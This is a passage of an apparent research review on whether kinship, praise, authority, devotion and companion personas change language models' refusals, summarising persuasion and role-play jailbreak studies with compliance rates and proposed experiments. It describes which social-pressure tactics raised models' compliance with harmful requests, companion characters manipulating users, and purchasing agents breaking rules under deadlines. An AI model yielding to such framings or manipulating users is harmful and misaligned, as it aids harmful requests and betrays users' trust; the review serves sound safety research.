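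The results suggest that describing a relationship can change a model's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same. They don't show that sycophancy and coercion have a common cause, because Hryszko did not measure sycophancy or vary the models' training. They also don't show whether trust affects refusals, because Hryszko had a category for refusing to take part but reported no rates for it. In the common account of jailbreaks, affection makes a model behave worse, but the trusting description made Gemini behave better.

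### Tests that could separate the explanations

Comparing base models with preference-trained ones is the most direct way to separate imitation from sycophancy, but the other explanations need different tests. Each prediction below assumes that only one mechanism is acting, so a mixed result would suggest that several are.

| Explanation | Prediction | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy learned in preference training | The framing has a larger effect after preference training, and a smaller one in less sycophantic versions of the same model | Measure the effect in the base model and after each stage of training, then vary only sycophancy |
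| Role-play | The effect depends on the character's morals and weakens when the model returns to its assistant character | Compare equally devoted characters with and without scruples, and add ordinary tasks partway through the conversation |
| Imitation | The base model already favours relatives, and preference training leaves the gap in log-odds about the same | Give base and preference-trained models matched requests from a sister and a stranger |
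| Inferred innocence | The request registers as less harmful, or the user as better intentioned, and only relationships relevant to the purpose have an effect | Measure harmfulness, apparent purpose and refusal separately, and include a close relationship that makes a bad purpose more likely |
| Bundling | Refusals stay low when neutral text of the same length replaces the love story | Test every combination of the love story, instructions, examples and fictional setting |

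## Controlled experiments on kinship, liking and social pressure

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) compared requests from a sister with requests from a stranger as part of a study of 126,000 conversations. The results are some of the strongest evidence for the effect claim, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the model, the request and the wording. The study used commercial chat models, not the base models that would best test the imitation explanation.

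### Seven principles and three models

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and co-author of the study, described seven principles by which people persuade each other. For each principle, the researchers wrote prompts that used it and control prompts of similar length, tone and context that did not. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt version.

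They grouped candidate substances from US government lists by type and tested each one in a pilot. From each group, they then chose one substance that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This left room for persuasion to make a difference, but it also means the results describe requests on which the models were already inconsistent.

Newer models often give part of an answer, so the researchers had another model score replies on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, an answer that held back important details as partial compliance, and a detailed answer as full compliance. Two people checked a sample, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the sample contained 70 conversations.

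Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. These figures count both partial and full answers, so some of the rise may be refusals that became partial answers. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of them.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt draws on | Control | Persuasive | Odds ratio |
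|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | Consistency with a smaller favour already granted | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to be returned | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | Kinship or shared identity | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |

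The odds ratios are calculated from the rounded percentages. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading such results as a ranking of the principles, because the size of an effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. The control column supports this warning, since the control prompts were all requests for the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. This 38-percentage-point gap between supposedly neutral prompts is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles.

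The commitment comparison is also less well controlled than the others. In the published example, the persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model complies with an easier request, while the control is a single question. The model has therefore already discussed a related subject and given a helpful answer before the real request, and either might affect the result as much as any tendency to be consistent.

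Liking comes closest to the idea that models give in to win approval, because the user offers approval. In the published example, the user praised how clearly the model explained things, while in the control the user only mentioned that the model had discussed the subject before. The 7-point increase is small, but a polite compliment is also a weak form of approval. Threatening to withdraw affection might have a larger effect or none.

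### How much difference a sister makes

In the published kinship example, the model plays a character in a short scene. A woman the character has never seen asks for the information in the control, while the character's sister asks in the persuasive version. Across all models and substances, the kinship prompts raised compliance by 22 points.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, highlights a much larger difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the stranger version of a request for one of the substances 6% of the time, and with the sister version 66% of the time. With 500 conversations per prompt, chance can't explain a gap that large. But this is one model and one substance, picked out as an example, so the average is a better guide to what kinship usually did.

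To apply the average to a request that models refuse more often, it helps to convert the percentages into odds:

odds with the control = 0.23 / 0.77 ≈ 0.30

odds with kinship = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

odds ratio = 0.82 / 0.30 ≈ 2.7

If a model complied with some other request only 1% of the time, and kinship multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.7 there as well, the model would comply about 2.7% of the time. The framing that adds 22 percentage points in the experiment would then add fewer than 2. Even that increase could matter to someone who can send the request hundreds of times.

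This calculation assumes that the odds ratio is the same for requests with very different refusal rates. One reason to doubt this is that the 2.7 comes from averages, which can understate the odds ratio for individual requests. For example, if a model complies with half of the requests 3% of the time and with the other half 43% of the time, and the sister framing quadruples the odds of compliance for both, the rates rise to 11% and 75%. Average compliance then goes from 23% to 43%, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.5, although the ratio for every request is 4.

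The effect also varies between requests and models. The Claude Haiku example has an odds ratio of about 30, which would raise a 1% compliance rate to more than 20%. A large change in percentage points therefore needn't carry over to a request that models almost always refuse, though this calculation isn't a prediction for any particular request.

### Earlier results from GPT-4o mini

A year earlier, the same group had published a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). It tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that did not reason before answering and is now well out of date. Half of the 28,000 conversations asked the model to call the user a jerk, and half asked for help making a regulated drug. Compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with persuasion. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell from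 about 39 percentage points to about 28.

The kinship prompt in this study was closer to the framing that the common account describes. In the control version of the insult request, the user said that few people understood them. The persuasive version added that the model did understand them and felt like family. This claim of a bond with the model itself, with no scene or third person, raised compliance from 2.1% to 46.5%.

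This is still hard to read as a model giving in to keep someone's affection. The user had said that the insult was fine, and relatives often tease each other in a way that strangers don't, so a claim to be family makes a friendly insult more appropriate. For the drug request, where teasing is irrelevant, the kinship prompt raised compliance from 29.6% to 54.2%. The odds ratio was about 40 for the insult and 2.8 for the drug, with the same model and principle, which is another reason not to expect a constant odds ratio.

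Praise had mixed results too. The model complied with the insult request 28.3% of the time when the control prompt praised humans, and 49.6% of the time when the prompt told the model it was impressive compared with other language models. Praise made no difference in the drug conversations, but compliance could hardly have risen there because it was already 99.9% with the control.

That control rate depended heavily on which control prompt was used. GPT-4o mini helped with the same drug request in 0.7% of conversations with one control prompt and 99.9% with another, though none of the control prompts was meant to be persuasive. Anyone who compared a persuasive prompt with the wrong control could have found almost any effect, including a large negative one. Testing a devoted persona against a single plain request would carry the same risk.

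In a small follow-up with GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was very high or very low with or without persuasion. The 2026 study found a 16-point increase, much smaller than the original study's increase of about 39 points. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the easier insult request in the first study. Because the models and the requests both changed, the two studies can't show how much of the drop came from better safety training.

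### What the sister and the compliment leave untested

Under the earlier classification of framings, the 2026 kinship example is a relationship between characters in a scene. The sister is neither the user nor someone who loves the model. She doesn't say that a refusal would hurt her, and nothing suggests that the relationship might end. The character the model plays isn't defined by devotion either, so the jump from 6% to 66% doesn't measure the effect of a devoted persona.

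Comparing a sister with an unknown woman also mixes kinship with familiarity and trust. Most people would be wary of a stranger who asked how to make a controlled substance, but would at least assume that a sister had a reason. Adding a colleague of twenty years, who is familiar but not kin, and an estranged sister could help separate these factors. If the estranged sister had the same effect as an ordinary one, affection would have little to do with the result.

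Meincke and colleagues suggest that models first learn social patterns from human text, and that people who reward polite and cooperative answers then train them to respond to social pressure as people do. The experiment wasn't designed to find out why persuasion works. All three models had been through both stages, so either imitation of human text or preference training could explain the results.

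The researchers mentioned to Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AI systems had no effect. This seems to suggest that the model is imitating human writing, which has many examples of people following other people and far fewer of anyone following the majority view of chatbots. But a model trained to please human judges might also give more weight to what humans think, and the researchers gave no figures.

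### Requests that models usually refuse

Two other studies used requests that models usually refused, so they give some idea of what happens when compliance is low.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, studied rank by having six models play pairs of characters, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. The researchers varied whether the senior or the junior character made a request, which came from a benchmark of things that models should refuse. Human judges agreed that the characters differed in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

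The models complied in 5.2% to 8.1% of cases when the junior character asked and 7.4% to 11.5% when the senior one did, an increase of 2.0 to 3.7 points depending on the model. The differences are small, but the odds ratios are about 1.3 to 1.7, close to the 1.6 for authority in the persuasion study, where models complied much more often to begin with. For authority, at least, assuming a constant odds ratio doesn't look unreasonable, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

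The measurements are fairly rough. The automated judge agreed with human raters only about four times in five, and the paper's separate comparison of model sizes shows a gap about half as large for two of the models. Changing who asked also changed the model's role. A model that answered as a teacher in one condition answered as a principal in the other, and it might refuse more as a principal for reasons unrelated to rank.

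The same study compared two models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The extra compliance with senior characters fell from 3.6 points to 3.4 in Mistral 7B and from 1.4 to 0.6 in OLMo 32B, but neither change was significant. If preference training made models submissive, one would expect the gap to widen. Vijjini and colleagues infer that the effect comes mainly from pretraining and from the conversation itself, but they did not test the base models, so it could also have arisen in supervised fine-tuning. The result may also not apply to romantic personas, since a model might learn to placate a lover at a different stage of training from the one where it learns to obey a boss.

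The second study, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, produced much larger effects. As noted earlier, it found that models refused less when the victim in a violent request was an intimate partner. The researchers sent 1,600 prompts to each of six systems, asking for messages that justified digital abuse. They varied the relationship with the victim, the type of abuse, the history of consent and how strongly the victim had resisted. Four of the systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, so the relationship could hardly affect whether they refused. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

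In this balanced set, ChatGPT failed to refuse 3.4% of the prompts about a stranger and 15.3% of those about a spouse or live-in partner. Claude failed to refuse 1 of 320 (0.3%) and 30 of 320 (9.4%), respectively. An odds ratio of 2.7 would have raised Claude's rate from 0.3% to less than 1%. Claude's rate for strangers is based on a single answer, so the true rate might be several times higher, but even a rise from 1% to 9.4% would be much steeper than the calculation for the sister predicted. A relationship can evidently make a large difference to requests that a model almost always refuses.

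The increases of 4.4 and 10.8 times mentioned earlier come from another part of the study, which used 300 matched pairs that differed only in the victim's label. The researchers drew more of these pairs from situations in which some system had already failed to refuse, because the label's effect can't be seen when both versions are refused. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the increases don't describe ordinary use.

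Most of Claude's failures were also partial. In 43 of the 54, it gave a warning and then wrote the message anyway. If only answers without a warning count as failures, its overall failure rate falls from 3.4% to 0.7%.

Nearly all of the 11 answers without a warning concerned a current or former partner, and all of them were about using technology to monitor someone. Couples sometimes agree to share their locations, but there is rarely an innocent reason to track a stranger, so the relationship label may have made the request seem less harmful. The prompts gave details of consent and resistance that should have ruled out an innocent reading, but a model could have given those details too little weight. The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

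### When a model notices the tactic

Reasoning models sometimes write that a user is trying to influence them. In Meincke and colleagues' liking conversations, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Two of the researchers told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants, and "compliance rates plummet". Time pressure worked on these models only after the researchers made it less conspicuous.

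If that is right, the average effect of a framing can hide two opposite effects. In the experiment, praise raised compliance from 19% to 26%. To use invented figures, about the same average would result if praise raised compliance to 33% in the 70% of conversations where the model treated it as sincere, and lowered it to 10% in the 30% where the model treated it as manipulation. The small average effect might therefore mean that praise is weak, or that it is strong but easy to detect.

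A devoted persona is much more conspicuous than a compliment, so detection could be a serious obstacle. The kinship prompts may have done well partly because sisters are common in stories.

Comparing conversations in which the model mentions manipulation with those in which it doesn't would be a misleading test, because a model may check for manipulation precisely when it has already classified a request as dangerous. A better test would keep the framing the same and add a neutral remark to a random half of the conversations, saying that users sometimes flatter models to get their way. Even then, the model might detect the tactic without mentioning it in its reasoning.

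### Asking for too much first

A tactic can also backfire with no sign that the model detected it. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. In the original 1975 experiment with people, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked only for the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but small effect.

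In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models. The small request was for the model's opinion on which institution in a group best fitted an accusation. The large request was to rank the whole group, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model answered each of the 60 pairs of requests 10 times under every condition. A reply counted as compliance only if two judging models from other companies both classified it that way.

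| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
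| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique raised compliance in four Claude models and lowered it in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in the other two models were too small to be significant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but the technique raised Opus 5's rate by 36.5 points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 23. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so they give no sign that the models whose compliance fell had recognized one.

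Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that complied much more readily with a sister, did the reverse of what people do under another kind of social pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a single level of susceptibility to social influence that a devoted persona could exploit.

The middle column shows why the choice of control matters. Answering one harmless factual question first lowered compliance in every model, by about 18 points on average. This drop goes against the intuition that a model becomes more accommodating once a conversation is under way, although one such question does little to establish a friendly relationship. For Haiku, the technique's 13.8% compliance rate is less than half the rate for asking directly, but it would look like an increase if the baseline were the 0.3% measured after a factual question.

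Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on an unrelated subject before the small one. All nine complied more often when the small request scaled back a related large one, so the concession itself seems to have helped. After an unrelated refusal, compliance rose by 16.8 points in Opus 5 but fell by 30.5 in Haiku. One plausible reason, according to Jordan, is that a model tries to stay consistent with what its refusal covered. A model that has declined to declare an objective ranking can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself.

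On requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, the technique produced no significant gains, and it lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send. When Jordan had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. The type of output requested can therefore affect compliance far more than any social framing.

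Jordan's main results all come from one kind of question, largely written by a model, so they don't support a general claim about persuasion. But they fit poorly with older rankings of persuasion techniques. According to Jordan, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that persuasive rewording made harmful requests succeed more often, and door-in-the-face ranked near the bottom of their forty techniques.

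### Pressure on purchasing agents

Social pressure can also lead a model to break a rule when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as purchasing assistants in an imaginary company and had an employee ask for toner cartridges. The models' instructions mentioned an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers then had the employee try nine kinds of pressure and recorded how often the model still chose a certified supplier. (Their "compliance" means obeying the rule, the opposite of compliance with a harmful request.)

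An urgent deadline was the most effective pressure. When the prompt stated the regulation neutrally and described enforcement as weak, every model obeyed it in at most 9% of trials under time pressure. This was a large drop for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which otherwise obeyed at least 84% of the time. Some other models already had low compliance in that setting without any pressure. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, obeyed only 8% of the time, so its fall to zero shows very little about urgency.

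Employees who simply said they were overriding the rule had less success with some models: GPT-OSS-120B complied in 67% of trials and Qwen in 12%. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat a blunt claim to authority as a challenge, but a deadline as a fact about the situation. If so, a devoted persona that demands obedience might do worse than one that presents a practical emergency, although none of the nine tactics tested involved affection.

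Time pressure had a much smaller effect in the persuasion study, where it raised compliance only from 54% to 63%. In the supplier study, an employee with a deadline had a legitimate reason to want fast delivery, and the certified suppliers took about a week while the others took two or three days. The models also had instructions to consider cost and delivery times, so their choices may reflect conflicting instructions more than any wish to please the employee.

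Signals about other companies could raise or lower compliance. With the same neutral wording and weak enforcement, news that a similar company had been fined raised how often Grok obeyed the rule from 8% to 92%. Each combination had only 25 trials, so a single percentage could easily be off by 10 points, but not by 80.

In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so the pressure generally didn't work by making the agent overlook it.

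## What is known about devoted personas and long emotional conversations

If devotion lowers refusals, as the common account holds, a model should refuse less often when it plays a character who loves the user and can't bear to lose them than when it plays an equally detailed character who merely likes the user. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The existing evidence ranges in strength from prompt writers' claims to careful experiments on related questions.

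### From prompt writers' claims to experiments

The weakest evidence is what people say about the jailbreaks they have written. The writer of the persona that Ackles and Whitson analysed considered the romance essential. Someone who has tried many versions of a prompt may well have good instincts about it, but if every version included a romance, they haven't seen how well the prompt works without one.

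A demonstration, such as the Mint reporter's test of boyfriend prompts, shows that a prompt can get a model to do what it would normally refuse. That may be all a developer needs to know before fixing the problem. But a single conversation doesn't show how often the prompt works, and it usually includes no comparison.

Attack papers often report high success rates. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, 2025) reports an average of 88.1% for psychological manipulation of models such as the now outdated GPT-4o.

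The best evidence comes from experiments that change the relationship and little else. Refusals fell with Meincke and colleagues' sister prompts and with the prompts that relabelled a victim as an intimate partner. These results make it more plausible that devotion could lower refusals too, but only by analogy, because nobody in those prompts loves the user.

### Why a high success rate doesn't identify the cause

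Searching for a prompt that works can inflate its reported success rate. Suppose an attacker writes 50 versions of a devoted persona, each with a true success rate of 20%, and tries each one 20 times. A typical version will succeed about 4 times, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one will succeed 8 or more times by luck. The attacker could then honestly report a 40% success rate for a prompt that works half as often. Testing that version again on new requests would correct this.

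Running the prompt again wouldn't show which part of it was responsible for the result. The best version may have done better because of a clearer instruction or a better example. A very high success rate can even limit how much the romance could have added. If the instructions and examples alone would have succeeded 90% of the time, the romance could have added at most 10 percentage points.

Deleting the love story from the finished prompt isn't quite a fair test either. Later sentences may refer to it, and the writer has tuned the rest of the prompt to fit it, so the prompt might fail because it no longer makes sense. It would be fairer to give two groups of writers the same number of attempts, require one group to use a lover and the other a colleague, and compare their best prompts on requests neither group has seen.

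Bundling can also affect research that isn't meant to produce a better attack. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to at most 10.4% under role-play, but in every model except Gemma, the switch to role-play also removed the system message, which may explain some of the drop.

### What students tried on a robot

People who write jailbreaks as a hobby are unusual, but a small pilot study gives some idea of what other people try. In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) asked 21 university students with no experience of manipulating language models to talk a small social robot, Misty II, into breaking its rules. The students believed a language model was producing the robot's replies, but a researcher was operating it from a script.

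Each student made three attempts in each of three imaginary scenarios, for a total of 189 attempts. In one, a student stuck alone in a college room during the pandemic tries to get a robot to say it loves them. In another, a runner who doesn't feel like training tries to get a robot coach to force them to train. In the third, a terrible singer wants an honest verdict from a robot that is supposed to spare people's feelings.

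One of the researchers sorted the attempts into five kinds. Many attempts fitted more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 189.

| Kind of appeal | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 128 | The singer has an important casting the next day and needs to know the truth |
| Gaslighting, including insults | 53 | The student insists that the robot should admit its love |
| Emotion | 39 | The student is sad, misses their friends and asks the robot to be one |
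| Role-play | 34 | The robot is to act as a judge in a music competition |
| Bargaining | 16 | The runner offers to train tomorrow instead |

The title comes from a student who claimed to be an orphan and asked the robot to be their mother. The researchers counted this as role-play, but it also appeals to pity and offers kinship, which shows that one short sentence can combine several kinds of framing.

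Students gave reasons about three times as often as they appealed to emotion. The scenarios partly determined this ratio, since the first told students they were attached to the robot, while the singer had an obvious practical reason for wanting the truth. The 189 attempts came from only 21 people, recruited by word of mouth, so a few students with a favourite tactic could change the totals considerably.

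The study can't show whether any of these appeals works, because what the students said didn't affect whether the robot broke its rule. The robot always kept the rule in its first two replies and broke it at random half of the time in its last. Abbo and colleagues suggest testing the students' sentences on real language models.

### Characters who are not in love with the user

Almost any character, devoted or not, may change what a model refuses. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the models answered more harmful questions in character than they did with no persona, but they also refused more harmless ones. The characters therefore seem to have made the models worse at telling harmful questions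 from harmless ones, not simply more obliging.

Some of the extra answers were probably also harmless. In one example, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, treated a violent question about a politician as a question about public criticism. Without the persona, it refused. Counting only refusals makes the persona look less safe in this example, even though its answer gave no help with violence.

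Michael Scott is also the closest of the eight to a people-pleaser, because his description mentions a "relentless desire to be liked". However, he wants his employees' affection, not the user's.

*AI Will Always Love You* (2025) tested older Llama models, with and without romantic-partner personas, on questions about abusive and controlling situations. The models rarely avoided a question, but they did so more often when they had a persona. The study measured gender stereotypes and included no requests for harmful help, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks, but it is a reason not to assume that a romantic role always makes a model more willing to answer.

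Insecurity may matter more than romance, since the supposed mechanism depends on a character who fears being unloved. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about oneself, such as being unlovable, worthless or capable. Models trained on the belief that they were worthless were 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the belief that they were worthy.

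These self-effacing models did not become more compliant with harmful requests. The researchers gave 313 harmful prompts to three models, and each refused 94% to 100% of them, whichever belief it had acquired. The same was true when the belief came from a prompt instead of training.

This is the nearest thing to a negative result for needy personas, but it is a weak one. With refusals so close to 100%, a modest effect would be hard to see. If the average odds ratio from the sister experiment applied here, a model that complied with 1% of the prompts would comply with about five more of the 313. The belief in being unlovable also took hold less well than the others, since training on it made models choose "worthless" answers more than "unlovable" ones. And the models had no relationship with the user to lose by refusing.

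### Does a long conversation wear a model down?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing fictional characters refused more harmful questions as conversations got longer, until they behaved much as they did without a persona. The researchers prepared conversations of more than 100 exchanges, cut them off at ten different points, and asked the same safety questions at each point. Their result contradicts the common assumption that a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

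The likely reason is that the models sounded less and less like Lestat or HAL, especially when the user asked for everyday things such as recipes and travel plans. They were moving back towards the assistant character, whereas Lu and colleagues saw emotional conversations move models away from it. The topic of a conversation may therefore matter more than its length.

A devoted persona might last longer than these characters did, because its user would probably mention the relationship all the time. The users in the prepared conversations asked interview or everyday questions and never declared their love. The harmful questions also came without warning, and an affectionate conversation that led up to a request gradually might produce a different result.

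*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested companion characters and found that they did get worse. The researchers created 1,300 situations, each with a simulated user, a companion character designed to suit that user, and a recent event to discuss. Ten models played the companions in conversations of one, three, five or seven turns, and another model judged whether each conversation contained the harmful behaviour it was meant to test for.

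| Model | One turn | Three turns | Five turns | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The average nearly tripled between one turn and seven, but this doesn't show that the models' safeguards weakened. One unsafe reply was enough to make the whole conversation count as unsafe, so a longer conversation gave a model more chances to fail. If a model had a constant 4.6% chance of failing at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in seven turns would be:

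1 − (1 − 0.046)⁷ ≈ 0.28

That is about the average the researchers observed, with no weakening at all.

They also found that the unsafe seven-turn conversations first went wrong at the first turn in about 16% of cases, at the second or third in 40%, at the fourth or fifth in 28%, and at the sixth or seventh in 16%. First failures became less common after the third turn, which is not what one would expect if growing closeness made the models steadily easier to influence. However, the conversations most prone to failure would tend to fail early, so those that remained were probably safer on average. Neither pattern can show whether an individual model becomes easier to influence over time.

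The simulated users also made failure more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers instructed them to press for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, and chose the model that played them partly because it provoked the most failures. Much of the harm was specific to companionship, such as a character manipulating or controlling the user. In the researchers' infidelity category, even GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the time. A controlling boyfriend character is a real safety problem, but a different one from a model helping with a harmful request because its persona loves the user.

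There is no comparison with the same users putting the same pressure on the same models without a companion character. After seven turns, the models ranged from 5.4% to 57.9%, a much wider spread than the average effect of conversation length. A companion app's choice of model may therefore matter more than how long its users' conversations last.

### Companions in closer to real use

Companion apps can do harm by going along with the user. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with several types of simulated vulnerable user. For one type, 26.6% of the 372 replies were harmful, while the scenarios specific to another type produced no harmful replies. Replika often repeated a user's damaging ideas or described a harmful habit as discipline. Replies that redirected the user or kept a boundary rarely caused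 harm.

This behavior resembles the sycophancy that protects a user's self-image. But Replika is built to be a companion, and these results don't distinguish the effect of the character it plays from the effect of the underlying model's training.

Seven turns are also very few compared with weeks of companionship. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults talk to role-play companions for a week and followed them for another week, collecting 17,305 exchanges. The timing and persistence of risky content varied more among users with problems such as depression, loneliness or social anxiety than among other users. The researchers tracked users' moods and risky content but not how often the companions refused, so it is unclear whether the companions were more compliant on the seventh day than on the first. Counting refusals in the same conversations would give a first answer,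 although users' requests might also change as they got used to a companion.

A bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (van der Velden, 2026), comes closer to changing only one thing. It put a sentence about the user before each of 124 messages on subjects such as love and loneliness. In one comparison, the sentence said the user felt either fine or distressed when disconnected. This changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's behaviour on five of eight measures, which included agreeing with the user and encouraging isolation. It changed GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour on only one, and weakly enough that chance could explain it.

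The thesis contradicts itself about the direction of some of these changes. The safest conclusion is that one sentence about a user's distress can change how a model handles companionship, and two models can respond quite differently. None of the measures counted refusals of harmful requests.

### An experiment on devotion

A direct test would separately vary whether the model plays a persona and whether its attitude toward the user is devoted, neutral or hostile. In three prompts, the model would play someone who adores the user, works with them or resents them. In three others, it would remain the assistant, and the prompt would say that the assistant and the user had grown close, worked together or fallen out. All six prompts should be equally long and give the same instructions, and none should tell the model to obey.

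The hostile versions help separate the effect of affection from that of drama. If a resentful ex-partner lowered refusals as much as an adoring partner, love would not explain the effect, but a vivid emotional story might. If all three personas lowered refusals equally, role-play would be the more likely cause. Devotion would look important only if the devoted versions lowered refusals more than the other two.

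Each version would need several wordings, since Meincke and colleagues' supposedly neutral controls differed so much among themselves.

The requests should be mild, such as asking for a basketball forecast, and the model should refuse them perhaps 80% of the time. The refusal rate then has room to rise or fall, and no harm is done if the model complies. If current models answer such requests too readily, researchers could train a small open model to refuse them. A newly learned refusal to discuss basketball may be easier to overcome than a refusal to help with violence, so researchers would later need to check the results against more serious requests.

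To test the explanation claim as well, the researchers would run all six prompts on three versions of one model: the base model, a preference-trained version, and a version trained to be less sycophantic. For the base model, they would compare the probabilities of helping and refusing. The anti-sycophancy training would have to leave refusals of the neutral prompts unchanged. If devotion had a smaller effect in the less sycophantic version, that would be good evidence for the common account.

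Researchers could also change the model's warmth without changing the prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes internal directions for opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, that change a model's behaviour in roughly opposite ways. It also compares the direction for a compliant persona with the direction for refusal. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exact opposites. In these models, a compliant persona is more than the absence of refusal, and a devoted persona might differ from both.

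### How many trials it would take

Suppose that the model complies with 20% of the neutral requests and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The approximate number of independent trials for each prompt is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3:

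n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Detecting an effect on requests that the model almost always refuses would take many more trials. For example, detecting a rise in compliance from 1% to 2.7% would take about 980 trials per prompt.

The 290 trials have to be independent, and repeated trials of the same request are not. A model that refuses one request nine times will probably refuse it a tenth time, so the tenth trial adds little information. The usual correction multiplies the number of trials by:

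1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of times the researchers repeat each request, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises 290 trials to about 1,070, or 107 different requests with ten trials each. Using the same requests with every prompt would offset some of this increase, because the differences between requests would partly cancel out.

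Testing the explanation takes more trials than testing the effect because it requires comparing two differences. If devotion raised compliance from 20% to 30% in the preference-trained model and had no effect in the less sycophantic one, detecting this would take about 540 independent trials for each prompt in each model. If the anti-sycophancy training only halved the effect, from 10 percentage points to 5, it would take about 2,250.

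Even that would take only 40,500 trials for six prompts and three versions of the model, about a third of the number of conversations that Meincke and colleagues ran. It would be harder to write enough different requests and to train a model to be less sycophantic without also changing how it refuses.

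## Defences and their costs to ordinary users

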